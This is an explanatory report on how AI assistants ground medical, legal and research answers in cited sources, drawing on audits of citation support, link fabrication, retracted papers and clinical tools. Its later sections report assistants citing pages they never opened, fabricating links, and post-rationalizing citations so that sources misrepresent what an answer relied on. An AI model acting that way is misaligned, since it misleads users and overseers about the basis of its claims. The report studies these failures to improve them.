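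Readers can't always trace a law firm's post back to the statute. JOLT Digest, an online publication of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, looked at law-firm websites and found that a substantial portion of the blogs and guides lacked a lawyer's byline, a review statement, or citations to statutes and official sources.

Vals may already have the data to count how often models cite primary and secondary sources. In a sample answer on its leaderboard page, the model listed eight sources and labelled each one primary or secondary. Seven were primary: six sections of the Virginia Code and an Iowa judgment, which is only persuasive in Virginia. The eighth, which the model correctly labelled secondary, was the official comment on the model law behind Virginia's statute, taken from a Kansas government site. If the other answers have the same labels, Vals could count them across all 208 questions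 and 91 models, after checking a sample of the labels by hand.

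## How well do medical assistants ground answers in studies and guidelines?

Most of the sources that medical assistants cite are real and come from hospitals, health agencies or journals. But many of the pages are explainers for patients, and the cited page often doesn't support the sentence that links to it. In a September 2026 audit of Google's AI Overviews, the cited pages supported only about 57% of the statements linked to them. Clinicians' tools such as OpenEvidence may do better, but in the largest comparison that favoured OpenEvidence, the company itself surveyed the doctors.

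### The right source for a medical question

Someone choosing a treatment usually needs a current guideline, or a systematic review if no guideline covers the question. A trial's report is the source for what the trial found. A drug's label, which a regulator such as the FDA approves, is the source for the drug's approved uses and doses. The label can't establish whether the drug works for anything else, because doctors also prescribe drugs for uses that no regulator has reviewed.

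Some developers teach models to rank medical evidence by study design. *Med-R³* (2025), a method for training models to search and reason about medicine, uses six levels. Systematic reviews and meta-analyses are at the top, followed by randomised trials, cohort studies, case-control studies, case reports, and finally background information or expert opinion. This ranking suits questions about whether a treatment works, where a review of all the trials is stronger evidence than any single trial. But it has no level for guidelines or drug labels, so a model that applied it to every question might treat a national guideline as expert opinion.

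According to *Introducing Answered with Evidence* (2025), high-quality evidence supports fewer than 20% of daily medical decisions in some specialties, so an assistant sometimes has no good source to cite. It should then tell the user how limited the evidence is, even if many health sites give confident advice.

### How a trial result changes on its way to a health site

In this invented example, researchers test a new heart drug on 5,000 people who have had a heart attack. Half get the drug and half get a placebo. After three years, the researchers count each person's most serious event.

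| Most serious event | Drug (2,500 people) | Placebo (2,500 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 75 | 75 |
| Heart attack | 60 | 65 |
| Hospital admission for chest pain | 65 | 110 |
| Any of these | 200 (8%) | 250 (10%) |

The share of people with any event fell from 10% to 8%, a relative reduction of 20% and an absolute reduction of 2 percentage points. At that rate, 50 people would have to take the drug for three years to spare one of them an event. Of the 50 events avoided, 45 were admissions for chest pain and none were deaths.

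According to the abstract, the drug reduced the combined risk of death, heart attack or admission for chest pain by 20% in people who had already had a heart attack. This is true but omits the separate result for each outcome. In the press release, the drug "cuts the risk of death, heart attack and hospital admission by 20%", which sounds as if each of the three fell by a fifth. A health site then publishes "New pill cuts heart deaths by 20%" and doesn't mention that everyone in the trial had already had a heart attack.

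Someone with high blood pressure who has never had a heart attack asks an assistant whether the pill would help them live longer. The assistant answers that the pill lowers the risk of dying from heart disease by 20%, and cites the health site. The citation is real and the page supports the sentence, but the answer is wrong.

If the assistant had opened the abstract, it would have learned that the trial covered a different kind of patient and that the 20% combined three outcomes. It would have needed the full report, which may be behind a paywall, to learn that the drug prevented no deaths. Apparently no one has published a count of how often medical assistants stop at the abstract.

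### Which health sites assistants cite

The search-marketing firm BrightEdge counted the sites that assistants cited for US health prompts in the week of 23 August 2026. ChatGPT cited nih.gov for 43% of the prompts, medlineplus.gov for 33%, mayoclinic.org for 27%, cdc.gov for 18% and clevelandclinic.org for 17%. These shares overlap because an answer can cite several sites. YouTube was the most cited site in Google's AI Overviews. Its presence had risen to about 1.8 times its June level in the week of 19 July, while that of clinical sources stayed about the same. BrightEdge doesn't disclose how many prompts it tracked.

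Government agencies and non-profit hospitals run all five of ChatGPT's top sites, but that doesn't make their pages primary sources. MedlinePlus explains health to patients, as does most of what Mayo Clinic and Cleveland Clinic publish for the public. A MedlinePlus page on a drug is commentary on the label and the trials, though it is usually careful.

In January 2026, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro 100 common health questions, requested links, and sorted the 615 usable sources by publisher (*Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, 2026). Medical institutions supplied 30.6% of the sources, government sites 19.3% and commercial health sites 12.4%. Journals supplied only 5.7%, about half as many as Wikipedia.

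That mix may be fine for someone who wants to know what causes a rash. The bigger problem is that readers usually can't check what the cited pages are based on. Only 39.2% of the pages listed any references, and only 13.3% of those from medical institutions did. About 41% of the pages were from before 2020 or had no visible date, so readers also couldn't tell whether a newer guideline had replaced the advice.

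A chatbot's mode can greatly change which sources it cites. Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026), in *Trust, truth and transparency*, asked nine chatbots six questions about surgery in August 2025. In its ordinary mode, ChatGPT-5 gave no references unless asked, and then took 54% of them from health portals, news sites and blogs. Its slower "Think" mode took 47% from journals. Three clinicians rated the sources' quality at an average of 2.39 out of 5 in the ordinary mode and about 4.5 in the slower one. Both versions are now old, and a journal article isn't always the better source. For example, one question was about the symptoms of appendicitis, for which a health service's page is probably as good as any paper.

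In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) compared Google's AI overviews with the ordinary search results below them. In September 2026, they searched Google for 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with doctors' grading criteria. An overview appeared for 96.4% of the questions. Overviews with citations cited 8.5 sources on average but included only 44.4% of the top five ordinary results. They relied more than the ordinary results on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on government health services and hospital systems such as Cleveland Clinic.

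The pages behind the overviews also scored slightly lower on four of six credibility measures, such as whether a reader could identify a qualified author or publisher. Xu and colleagues, however, found that overviews for trending searches cited more credible sites than ordinary search did. Their study rated whole sites rather than individual pages, and few of its queries resembled a patient's question. In either case, a switch from Cleveland Clinic to WebMD mostly replaces one secondary source with another.

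### Does the page support the sentence?

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a health citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for this user and what they plan to do. In the example of the invented heart pill, the source exists and supports the claim but isn't adequate for the user. Most research so far has dealt with the second question.

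SourceCheckup, by Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford, was an early large test. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), the researchers' own account, describes how it works. Software generates medical questions from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, articles for doctors from the reference service UpToDate, and posts on Reddit's r/AskDocs forum. A model answers each question and gives its sources. The software splits the answer into single statements, and GPT-4 compares each one with the sources.

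Doctors also judged hundreds of the statements. GPT-4 agreed with their consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another, so the researchers used it to check the rest. In total, they tested five models on 1,200 questions and checked more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources.

GPT-4 with web search performed best, but about 30% of its statements had no support in any of its sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. If the unsupported statements had been scattered at random, only 17% of answers with five statements would have been fully supported (0.7<sup>5</sup>). They must therefore have been concentrated in certain answers, partly because of the type of question. Only 30% of answers to questions based on Reddit posts, where patients ask in their own words, were fully supported, the lowest share for any type of question.

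One of the unsupported statements recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. The source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and need less energy. The test was lenient in that a statement passed if any source in the answer supported it, even if the answer had cited a different source for it.

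Those figures are from February 2024, and the models are long out of date. Agnoli and colleagues' more recent audit addresses the same question. They split the overviews into 24,060 statements and used HallOumi, a model trained for this purpose, to compare each cited statement with the pages it cited. They could check about half of the statements. Another 20.8% were factual claims with no citation, and the rest were headings, conversational text or statements with a cited page that wouldn't open.

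HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the statements it could check. It was stricter than the human coders, so the researchers corrected for its errors and got 56.7%, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%. One unsupported statement was advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which did not appear on any of the pages the overview cited.

This doesn't mean grounding has got worse since 2024, because SourceCheckup used different questions, a different checker and a more lenient rule. Xu and colleagues found that only 11% of claims in AI Overviews for trending searches were unsupported. HealthBench questions are unusually long, averaging about 44 words, and support was slightly lower for the more complex ones.

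Google's overviews were also less likely to cite any sources for questions that Agnoli and colleagues classed as high-risk, such as possible emergencies. The share without sources was 17.6% for these questions and 9.4% overall. Much of that gap comes from long questions, because it shrank when the researchers looked only at shorter ones.

GPT-4.1 then graded the overviews against the doctors' criteria. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness, losing points mostly for omissions. For 2,065 of the questions, doctors had named specific false or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made at least one of them.

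Better-supported overviews didn't score higher for accuracy and completeness. The correlation between grounding and the combined score was 0.01, and overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. The model may have answered largely from memory, or the cited pages may have supported its claims but been wrong or out of date, like the site that reported the heart pill. A citation check can find unsupported sentences, but a high score gives a patient little reason to trust the answer.

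### Real papers behind the wrong claims

An assistant that cites research papers directly avoids secondary commentary, but it can still cite the wrong paper. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave agents access to ten biomedical databases and asked them questions that science hasn't settled. Three models with published weights, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, produced 4,863 citations, of which only 0.7% pointed to a record that didn't exist.

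GLM-5.1 then read the title and abstract behind each real citation and compared them with the claim:

| Verdict | Share of real citations |
|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 37.4% |
| Partly supports it | 46.7% |
| Doesn't support it | 15.9% |

In one case, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective against symptomatic disease. The figure was roughly right and the model named the right trial, but the PubMed number it gave belonged to a study of eye disease. Most numbers in the range PubMed has used belong to some article, so a mistaken number will usually lead to a real paper on another subject. This may partly explain why so few citations failed to open.

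The 15.9% figure is uncertain. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged the same citations, it found 10.6% unsupported, and a small check by people without medical training flagged fewer than the models did. Reading 149 of the papers in full gave a similar figure, 16.1%. Jeong also tested stronger agents, including GPT-5.5, but didn't audit their citations, so the figure isn't direct evidence about them.

The very low rate of invented papers seems to contradict Romanov and colleagues' test on heart physiology, in which two of the seven agents made up many of the papers they cited. The results probably differ because Romanov and colleagues asked for a long list of papers on a narrow subject, which led agents that couldn't find enough to make some up. Jeong's agents didn't have to cite a minimum number of papers.

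A language model wrote reference answers for the OpenBioRQ benchmark, and about 74% of the papers those answers cited didn't support the claim, so Jeong didn't use the answers for grading. Researchers who score an assistant's citations against an answer key should first check who wrote the key.

### Can models judge a study?

An assistant also has to judge how far to trust a trial report. Reviewers do this by assessing the study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design pushed the result in one direction. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) describes a model that picked out the sentence saying a trial was open-label, so that people knew which treatment they were getting, and wrongly rated the risk of bias as high. The experts had relied on the same sentence and rated it as low. Knowing the treatment can easily affect how much pain a patient reports, but it can hardly affect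 whether a blood test is positive. A model that treats "open-label" as a bad sign in every trial will discard good ones.

Models can also count one trial several times. Investigators often publish a main report, then a longer follow-up and analyses of particular groups of patients. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models gave such reports too much credit even when they recognised that the reports all came from one trial. GPT-4o behaved similarly in the tests of citation laundering, where it usually identified a claim's weak origin but still presented the claim as established. One remedy the lineage study tried was telling the model to group the evidence by trial before judging it.

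Models also have trouble when guidelines change. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tested models on recommendations that a later guideline had changed. In the easiest version, a model got the old recommendation, its year, and supporting evidence from the new guideline. In the harder versions, it got only the old recommendation or only the topic. Even with the new evidence, models sometimes failed to revise the recommendation properly. Retrieving the current guideline is therefore necessary but may not be enough, especially if the prompt also contains the old advice.

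### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers they no longer endorse, usually because of serious error or misconduct. A retracted trial is like an overruled court case in that the original text still looks convincing, so an assistant has to look up its status.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers. The models wrongly classed 82% to 88% of these papers as not retracted. They also wrongly flagged 28 of 34,070 sound papers as retracted. Models working from memory therefore can't be trusted to spot retracted papers, though they seldom reject good ones.

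Tools with search did better, though not well. Between June and September 2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026). Two questions asked for an overview of the topic and for relevant articles, one asked for a summary of the paper, and two asked directly about the retraction. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the 15 papers.

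SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which were built for research, didn't manage it for any paper. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that these tools search databases that aren't updated regularly. SciSpace's overviews included the retracted paper without a warning in 8 of 15 cases, compared with 2 of 15 for Microsoft Copilot. OpenEvidence, which they tested on only some of the papers, did well in the overviews but poorly when they asked it which papers had been retracted.

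A tool may use few retracted papers only because it fails to find them. *AI misuse of retracted literature* asked three models questions based on 93 retracted papers about stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek based 1. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper a question was about, so DeepSeek may have used so few because it couldn't find them.

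### Search tools for clinicians

OpenEvidence, a free service for US clinicians, answers medical questions with references to the literature. The review *OpenEvidence* reports that co-founder Daniel Nadler has described its sources as US government material, such as FDA pages, and licensed journals, such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A *JAMA* study, summarised in the French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026), found that more than 950,000 US clinicians asked the service 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026, about 33% of them on treatment and 14% on diagnosis. The study measured use, not accuracy, and three of its authors work for the company.

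Two comparisons from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether medical assistants beat general models. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system, compared two clinicians' tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reported that Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing-exam questions and OpenEvidence scored 89.6%. On realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%.

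Those two tests are public, so general models may have seen the answers in training. The team added 100 real questions from doctors, and the general models again did better. Spichak (2026) writes in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that 12 doctors rated these answers for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety. They didn't rate the sources, so the study can't show which tool grounds its answers better.

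OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest, because they had earlier asked the company for access to its system for a competing product. Oermann stands by the results and says the team disclosed its interests as the rules required.

The second comparison did ask about sources. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 doctors compare pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The doctors didn't know which system had written which answer, and they judged questions from their own specialty. The score for each system is

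(wins − losses) / comparisons

so a system that doctors prefer as often as they reject it scores 0. OpenEvidence scored +25 points for accuracy and +39 for source quality, its best result. The general models had web search too.

In the main analysis, the doctors saw the answers without their citations, so they had to judge the sources from phrases like "guidelines recommend". A second group, which did see the citations, gave similar results, but the typical doctor spent only about two minutes rating each comparison on five qualities, so probably few of them opened the references. The +39 for source quality therefore measures how well sourced an answer appears to a specialist. It doesn't show that the cited papers support what the answer says.

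Feng and colleagues are not affiliated with OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions from its own users, ran the survey and paid the doctors. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed the evaluation, and about half of those already had accounts. OpenEvidence still came out ahead on questions from HealthBench and, by a smaller margin, among doctors without accounts.

Smaller outside studies have looked more closely at particular weaknesses. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports errors in OpenEvidence's answers about medicines, including a dangerously high dose and misread research. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries tested OpenEvidence on ten common conditions and rated about 88% of the searches completely or almost entirely accurate. However, the answers matched management guidelines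 better in the United States than elsewhere, so a doctor in Kenya may get an answer that accurately cites a guideline meant for another country.

OpenEvidence has changed since June. In July it launched EvidenceGrade, which *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) describes as a feature that grades medical literature with GRADE, a widely used system for rating evidence. Reviewers normally use GRADE to rate all the evidence on one outcome, such as deaths. If the feature rates papers one at a time, it could give the trial of the invented heart drug a high grade without showing that the drug prevented no deaths. In September the company released new models, and *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported that one of them got a perfect score on the licensing-exam questions.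 Those questions have one right answer and require no sources, so the score doesn't show whether the citations have improved.

### What citations do to doctors

Doctors can in principle catch a bad answer, and citations are supposed to help them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors answered clinical questions first alone, then with a model's answer and its sources. They also judged whether each source supported the answer.

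When a doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctor adopted the model's answer 77% of the time if at least one source seemed to support it, and 34% of the time if none did. When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer only 35% of the time if at least one source seemed to support the model's answer, and 92% of the time if none did.

The researchers didn't assign the supporting sources at random, so some of the difference may come from the questions. A wrong answer with a supporting source is probably also more plausible to begin with. Still, the doctors had looked at the sources, and in most of these cases they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. To catch such an error, a doctor would have to assess the source's quality and check whether other evidence disagrees with it, which takes much longer than confirming that the source matches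 the sentence.

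## Do citations show what an assistant relied on?

A citation gives readers a place to check a claim, but it often doesn't show where the assistant got the claim. Links from the main assistants usually open, and the pages are usually about the right subject, but they support the specific claim much less often. In an October 2026 test, two models had opened only a small fraction of the pages they cited.

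There are four separate questions to ask about a citation:

- Does the link work?
- Does the page support the claim?
- Did the assistant open the page?
- Did the answer depend on the page?

Misgrounded legal answers and the mismatched papers in OpenBioRQ are cases where the cited source doesn't support the claim. A reader can detect this by following the link, but nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the assistant opened a page or used it.

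### Reading the blog and citing the study

Suppose someone asks whether a short nap improves memory. The search returns a sleep clinic's blog post, which reports that a 20-minute nap improved recall by 12% in a university trial and links to the journal article. The assistant reads the blog post but cites the article in its answer, because a journal looks like a better source than a clinic.

The link works, and the article does report the 12%. But the assistant took its answer entirely from the blog and never opened the article. If the blog left out that everyone in the trial was a student in their early twenties, the answer probably will too, and the reader will still see a journal citation beside the answer.

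Asta, a research tool from the Allen Institute for AI, is designed to extract quotes from the papers it retrieves and to be able to cite other papers that those quotes mention, using their abstracts. In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2025) asked Asta ten questions about research evaluation, twice each, in autumn 2025. In both rounds, five of the ten reports cited more papers than Asta had found relevant in its search. For a question about the h-index, a measure of researchers' impact, it found 30 relevant papers and cited 40.

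Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa call the selection process opaque. If Asta cites papers mentioned in the quotes, though, that would explain at least some of the surplus. Asta has the abstract of such a paper, which is more than the assistant in the nap example had.

### Links that lead nowhere

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links that ten models and agents had given in answer to research questions. They counted a link as fabricated if it failed to open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. A real page that failed to open and that the archive had missed would therefore also count as fabricated.

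By this measure, two deep research agents fabricated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search. Google's agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, fabricated 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's fabricated 3.5%. The combined rate is closer to Google's because its agent supplied nearly three quarters of the two agents' links.

Comparing products from the same company is more informative. Google's deep research mode fabricated links much more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search, which fabricated only 4.8% of them. OpenAI's deep research agent fabricated links less often than its search models, which fabricated between 5.4% and 8.8%. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only addresses it has visited, but they couldn't check this. All ten systems tested are now old.

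Fabricated links are probably the easiest of these faults to fix, because software can test whether a link opens. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for this and let them correct their own citations. The share of links the tool found broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked it or charged for access. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links it had already flagged.

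This fix could also hide what the model relied on. If a model replaces a dead link after writing the sentence, it is searching for a page to fit the claim. Rao and colleagues measured only whether the links opened, so we don't know how many of the replacements supported the text.

### Working links, unsupported claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions from two public benchmarks. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was about the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. A language model judged relevance and support. These are the results for four of the models:

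| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The support figures are probably somewhat too low. A claim counted as unsupported if the judge was uncertain, and a citation at the end of a passage was matched to every uncited sentence before it, even if it applied only to the last one. Still, a reader who checks only that GPT-5.4's links lead to pages on the right topic would miss a lot of unsupported claims.

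When Onweller and colleagues allowed more searching by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Links and relevance hardly changed. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload. Another possibility is that after a long search, a model writes sentences that combine several pages, so no single page supports the whole sentence.

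Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, used a method that shows more precisely what went wrong. They split each answer into statements. For every pair of a statement and a listed page, they recorded whether the answer cited the page for that statement and whether the page supported it. Here is what that might look like for an invented answer about California's breach law:

| Statement | Law firm's post | Statute | News story |
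|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses have 30 days to notify people | Cited, supports | Supports | Supports |
| The needs of the police can justify a delay | Cited | Supports | – |
| Large breaches require a sample notice to the Attorney General | – | Cited, supports | – |
| The fine doubles after 60 days | – | Cited | – |

Two of the answer's four citations are accurate, so its citation accuracy is 50%. Of the five places where a page supports a statement, the answer cites two, so its thoroughness is 40%. The claim about fines has no support anywhere. The claim about the police does have support, but not in the law firm's post that the answer links to. The answer also lists a news story that it never cites, which makes it look better researched than it is.

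Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested deep research agents in 2025 and found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%. They found no support in any listed page for 74.6% of the statements from You.com's agent and 97.5% of those from Perplexity's. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentages, because the researchers used a language model to judge support, and its judgments on 100 test cases correlated only moderately with people's (0.62). They also had to leave out the roughly 15% of pages that wouldn't open, so a statement based on a paywalled article could count as unsupported.

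### Pages cited but never opened

Researchers need a log of an assistant's actions to find out whether it opened a page. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, had such logs for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, which each wrote 65 reports. Luna cited 496 pages and opened 95 of them (19%), while Sonnet cited 1,458 and opened 34 of them (2%). Each model wrote about two thirds of its reports without opening any of the pages it cited.

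The models did receive some text from these pages. Luna worked mostly from search extracts of about 585 characters, or roughly 90 words. Sonnet may have received longer extracts, since the 2% counts only explicit requests for a full page.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested whether relying on extracts affected the reports. They checked whether each report's main conclusions left out an important qualification that appeared in the cited pages. They then had the models write the reports again with the full text of those pages, with instructions to claim no more than the evidence showed, or with both.

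| What the model had | Overstated conclusions, Luna | Overstated conclusions, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full pages | 23% | 51% |
| Full pages and instructions | 12% | 25% |

In one report, Luna wrote that one paper's method "appears stronger" than another's. When it later had the full papers, Luna noted that the two teams had tested their methods under different conditions, so the scores didn't show which method was better.

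GPT-5 judged the conclusions, and a human annotator agreed with only 62% of its verdicts that a conclusion was overstated. The absolute percentages are therefore less reliable than the differences between rows, which suggest that telling an assistant to be careful helps much more when it also has material to work with.

Assistants also retrieve many pages that they don't cite. Ahrefs' *Why ChatGPT Cites One Page Over Another (Study of 1.4M Prompts)* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2 cited about half of the pages it retrieved, but the share varied widely by source. ChatGPT cited 88% of the pages from its general web search, 1.9% of those from a separate Reddit feed, and 0.4% of those from an academic feed. Reddit supplied about two thirds of the uncited pages.

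Ahrefs concludes that ChatGPT learns from Reddit but credits other sites. If that is true, an answer might rely heavily on a forum while linking only to respectable sites. But Ahrefs also points out that ChatGPT may never have opened many of the pages it retrieved, so it could have received hundreds of Reddit titles and used none of them.

### Testing what an answer depended on

Even if a log shows that an assistant opened a page, the page may not have affected the answer. A model may produce an answer from its training and then cite whichever page fits. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalization. For example, a model may have learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a page containing that fact. The citation is correct even though the answer didn't come from the page.

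Researchers could test whether an assistant relied on a page by changing the page and asking the question again. For example, they could change 30 days to 45 in the assistant's copy of section 1798.82. If the assistant still answers 30, it got the number from somewhere else. The test is less useful when several pages agree, because changing any one of them might not change the answer even if the assistant used them all.

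Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used a different test, adapted from earlier work. They gave a model five passages and had it answer a question, citing one passage for each sentence. They then copied four words from a sentence of the answer into a passage the model hadn't cited for that sentence, and ran the model again.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an episode of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

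A model might have cited the altered passage anyway, so the researchers measured the effect as

*P*(cites the passage with the added words) − *P*(cites the passage without them)

This subtraction can reverse the result. In one version of the test, the words were added to passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. On one set of questions, the model cited all of these passages without the added words and 84% with them, so the effect was −16 percentage points. Without the subtraction, the 84% would have looked like a large positive effect.

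In the main version, the added words moved 9% to 15% of citations on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3% on a set based on other web pages. Developers had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these agents did no better overall. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that developers need to reward honest citation separately.

These were all small models with 7 billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for the large assistants of 2026. The test can also be too strict, because after the change the cartoon summary contains part of the answer, so citing it isn't entirely unreasonable. It can be too lenient as well, since a model that answers from memory and then cites the right page would pass.

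### Partisan sites without a label

A citation can pass all four questions and still mislead a reader who doesn't know who published the page. In September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of chatbots' election answers through *Politico*. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of 168 answers from seven chatbots cited at least one partisan site styled as local news. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source the text named.

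ChatGPT cited these sites in 70.8% of its answers, the most of the seven chatbots, and Grok in 29.2%, the least. These percentages fit 24 answers per chatbot, which would mean 17 answers against 7, so small differences between chatbots mean little. NewsGuard picked the twelve sites that the prompts involved, six on each side, so the 48.2% probably overstates how often this happens with ordinary election questions. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest. In May, it announced that its browser extension would show its ratings next to the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite (NewsGuard, 2026), and Novaknown gives the price as $4.95 a month.

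The missing information was sometimes easy to find. In August, a local newspaper, the Juneau Independent, had reported that the organisation American Independent Media was behind one of the sites, The Alaska Independent, and that the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind another, The Alaska Navigator. A voter couldn't have guessed either backer from the sites' names, but an assistant could probably have found the report with one more search.

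*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes sites of unknown origin that targeted key US House races. The sites appeared in ChatGPT's answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. An assistant that cites such a site should at least tell the user that it couldn't establish who runs the site.

Search engines have similar problems. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots failed less often than search engines in its tests, and that state-controlled and state-aligned media appeared at largely similar rates in AI citations and search links.

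### What a good disclosure contains

A source disclosure is a statement in the answer of what the assistant read and whether the original was among it. For a claim that the user may act on, it should cover:

- the text that the assistant took the claim from
- whether the assistant read the original and, if it didn't, why not
- the date or version of the text
- any stake the publisher has in the claim

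Suppose an assistant has read Pillsbury's post about California's breach law but couldn't open the statute. A poor sentence would be "California businesses have 30 calendar days to notify people of a data breach (Civil Code, section 1798.82)." A good one would be "Since 1 January 2026, California businesses have had 30 calendar days to notify people of a data breach, according to a post by the law firm Pillsbury. I couldn't open section 1798.82 of the Civil Code, which is worth checking for exceptions."

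The poor sentence is true and its citation is correct, but a reader would naturally assume that the assistant had read the section and found nothing else that mattered. A general warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't correct that assumption, because it applies equally to claims the assistant checked and claims it didn't.

Such a disclosure in every sentence would make an answer hard to read. It makes more sense to disclose sources fully for the one or two claims that decide the answer, and to cover the rest in a short note at the end.

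The disclosure should also come from the software's log of what the assistant opened, not from the model's own account, because a model can add a disclosure after writing the answer, just as it can add a citation. The log can confirm that the assistant opened the post and not the statute, though it can't show which page the answer depended on. Asta uses a simple, related label, marking claims for which it found no relevant passage as "LLM memory".

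### Do readers check?

None of these audits measured how often readers open the links, and NewsGuard didn't test whether voters believed the answers. DeepTRACE is based on a study in which participants tried such tools and identified 16 common failures. People can evidently notice poor sourcing when researchers ask them to look at it, but that is weak evidence of what they do when they just want an answer.

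Checking a model's sources doesn't always help. Doctors who had judged the sources for themselves still often abandoned a correct answer when a source seemed to support the model's wrong one.

Checking citations also takes a long time. Google's agent in Rao and colleagues' study produced about 113 links per question. At one minute per link, a reader would need nearly two hours to check them all, and would still not know which pages the agent had read. Most readers could check a single claim before acting on it, and if the assistant disclosed that it hadn't opened the statute, they would know which claim to check.

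## Can assistants be taught to use originals and say when they have not?

Developers can encourage an assistant to use originals by adding rules about sources to its instructions, building those rules into the surrounding software, or training the model. Research systems that use these methods have produced better answers overall, but their tests rarely measure how often the assistant used originals before and after the change. Getting an assistant to say when it has not used the original looks easier, because software can record which pages the assistant opened.

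### Rules in the prompt

The easiest method is to tell the model what to prefer. In June 2025, Anthropic described how it had built Claude's research mode, in which a lead agent splits up a question and other agents search for answers to each part. Its early agents chose content farms over what the company called "authoritative but less highly-ranked sources like academic PDFs or personal blogs". Anthropic said that adding rules of thumb about source quality to the prompts helped, but the passage quoted by Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, gives no figure for the improvement.

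The mention of personal blogs suggests that Anthropic cared more about a source's quality than about whether it was the original. But in one of its published example prompts, Anthropic tells the searching agent to watch for unnamed sources, marketing language, and news aggregators used in place of the original source.

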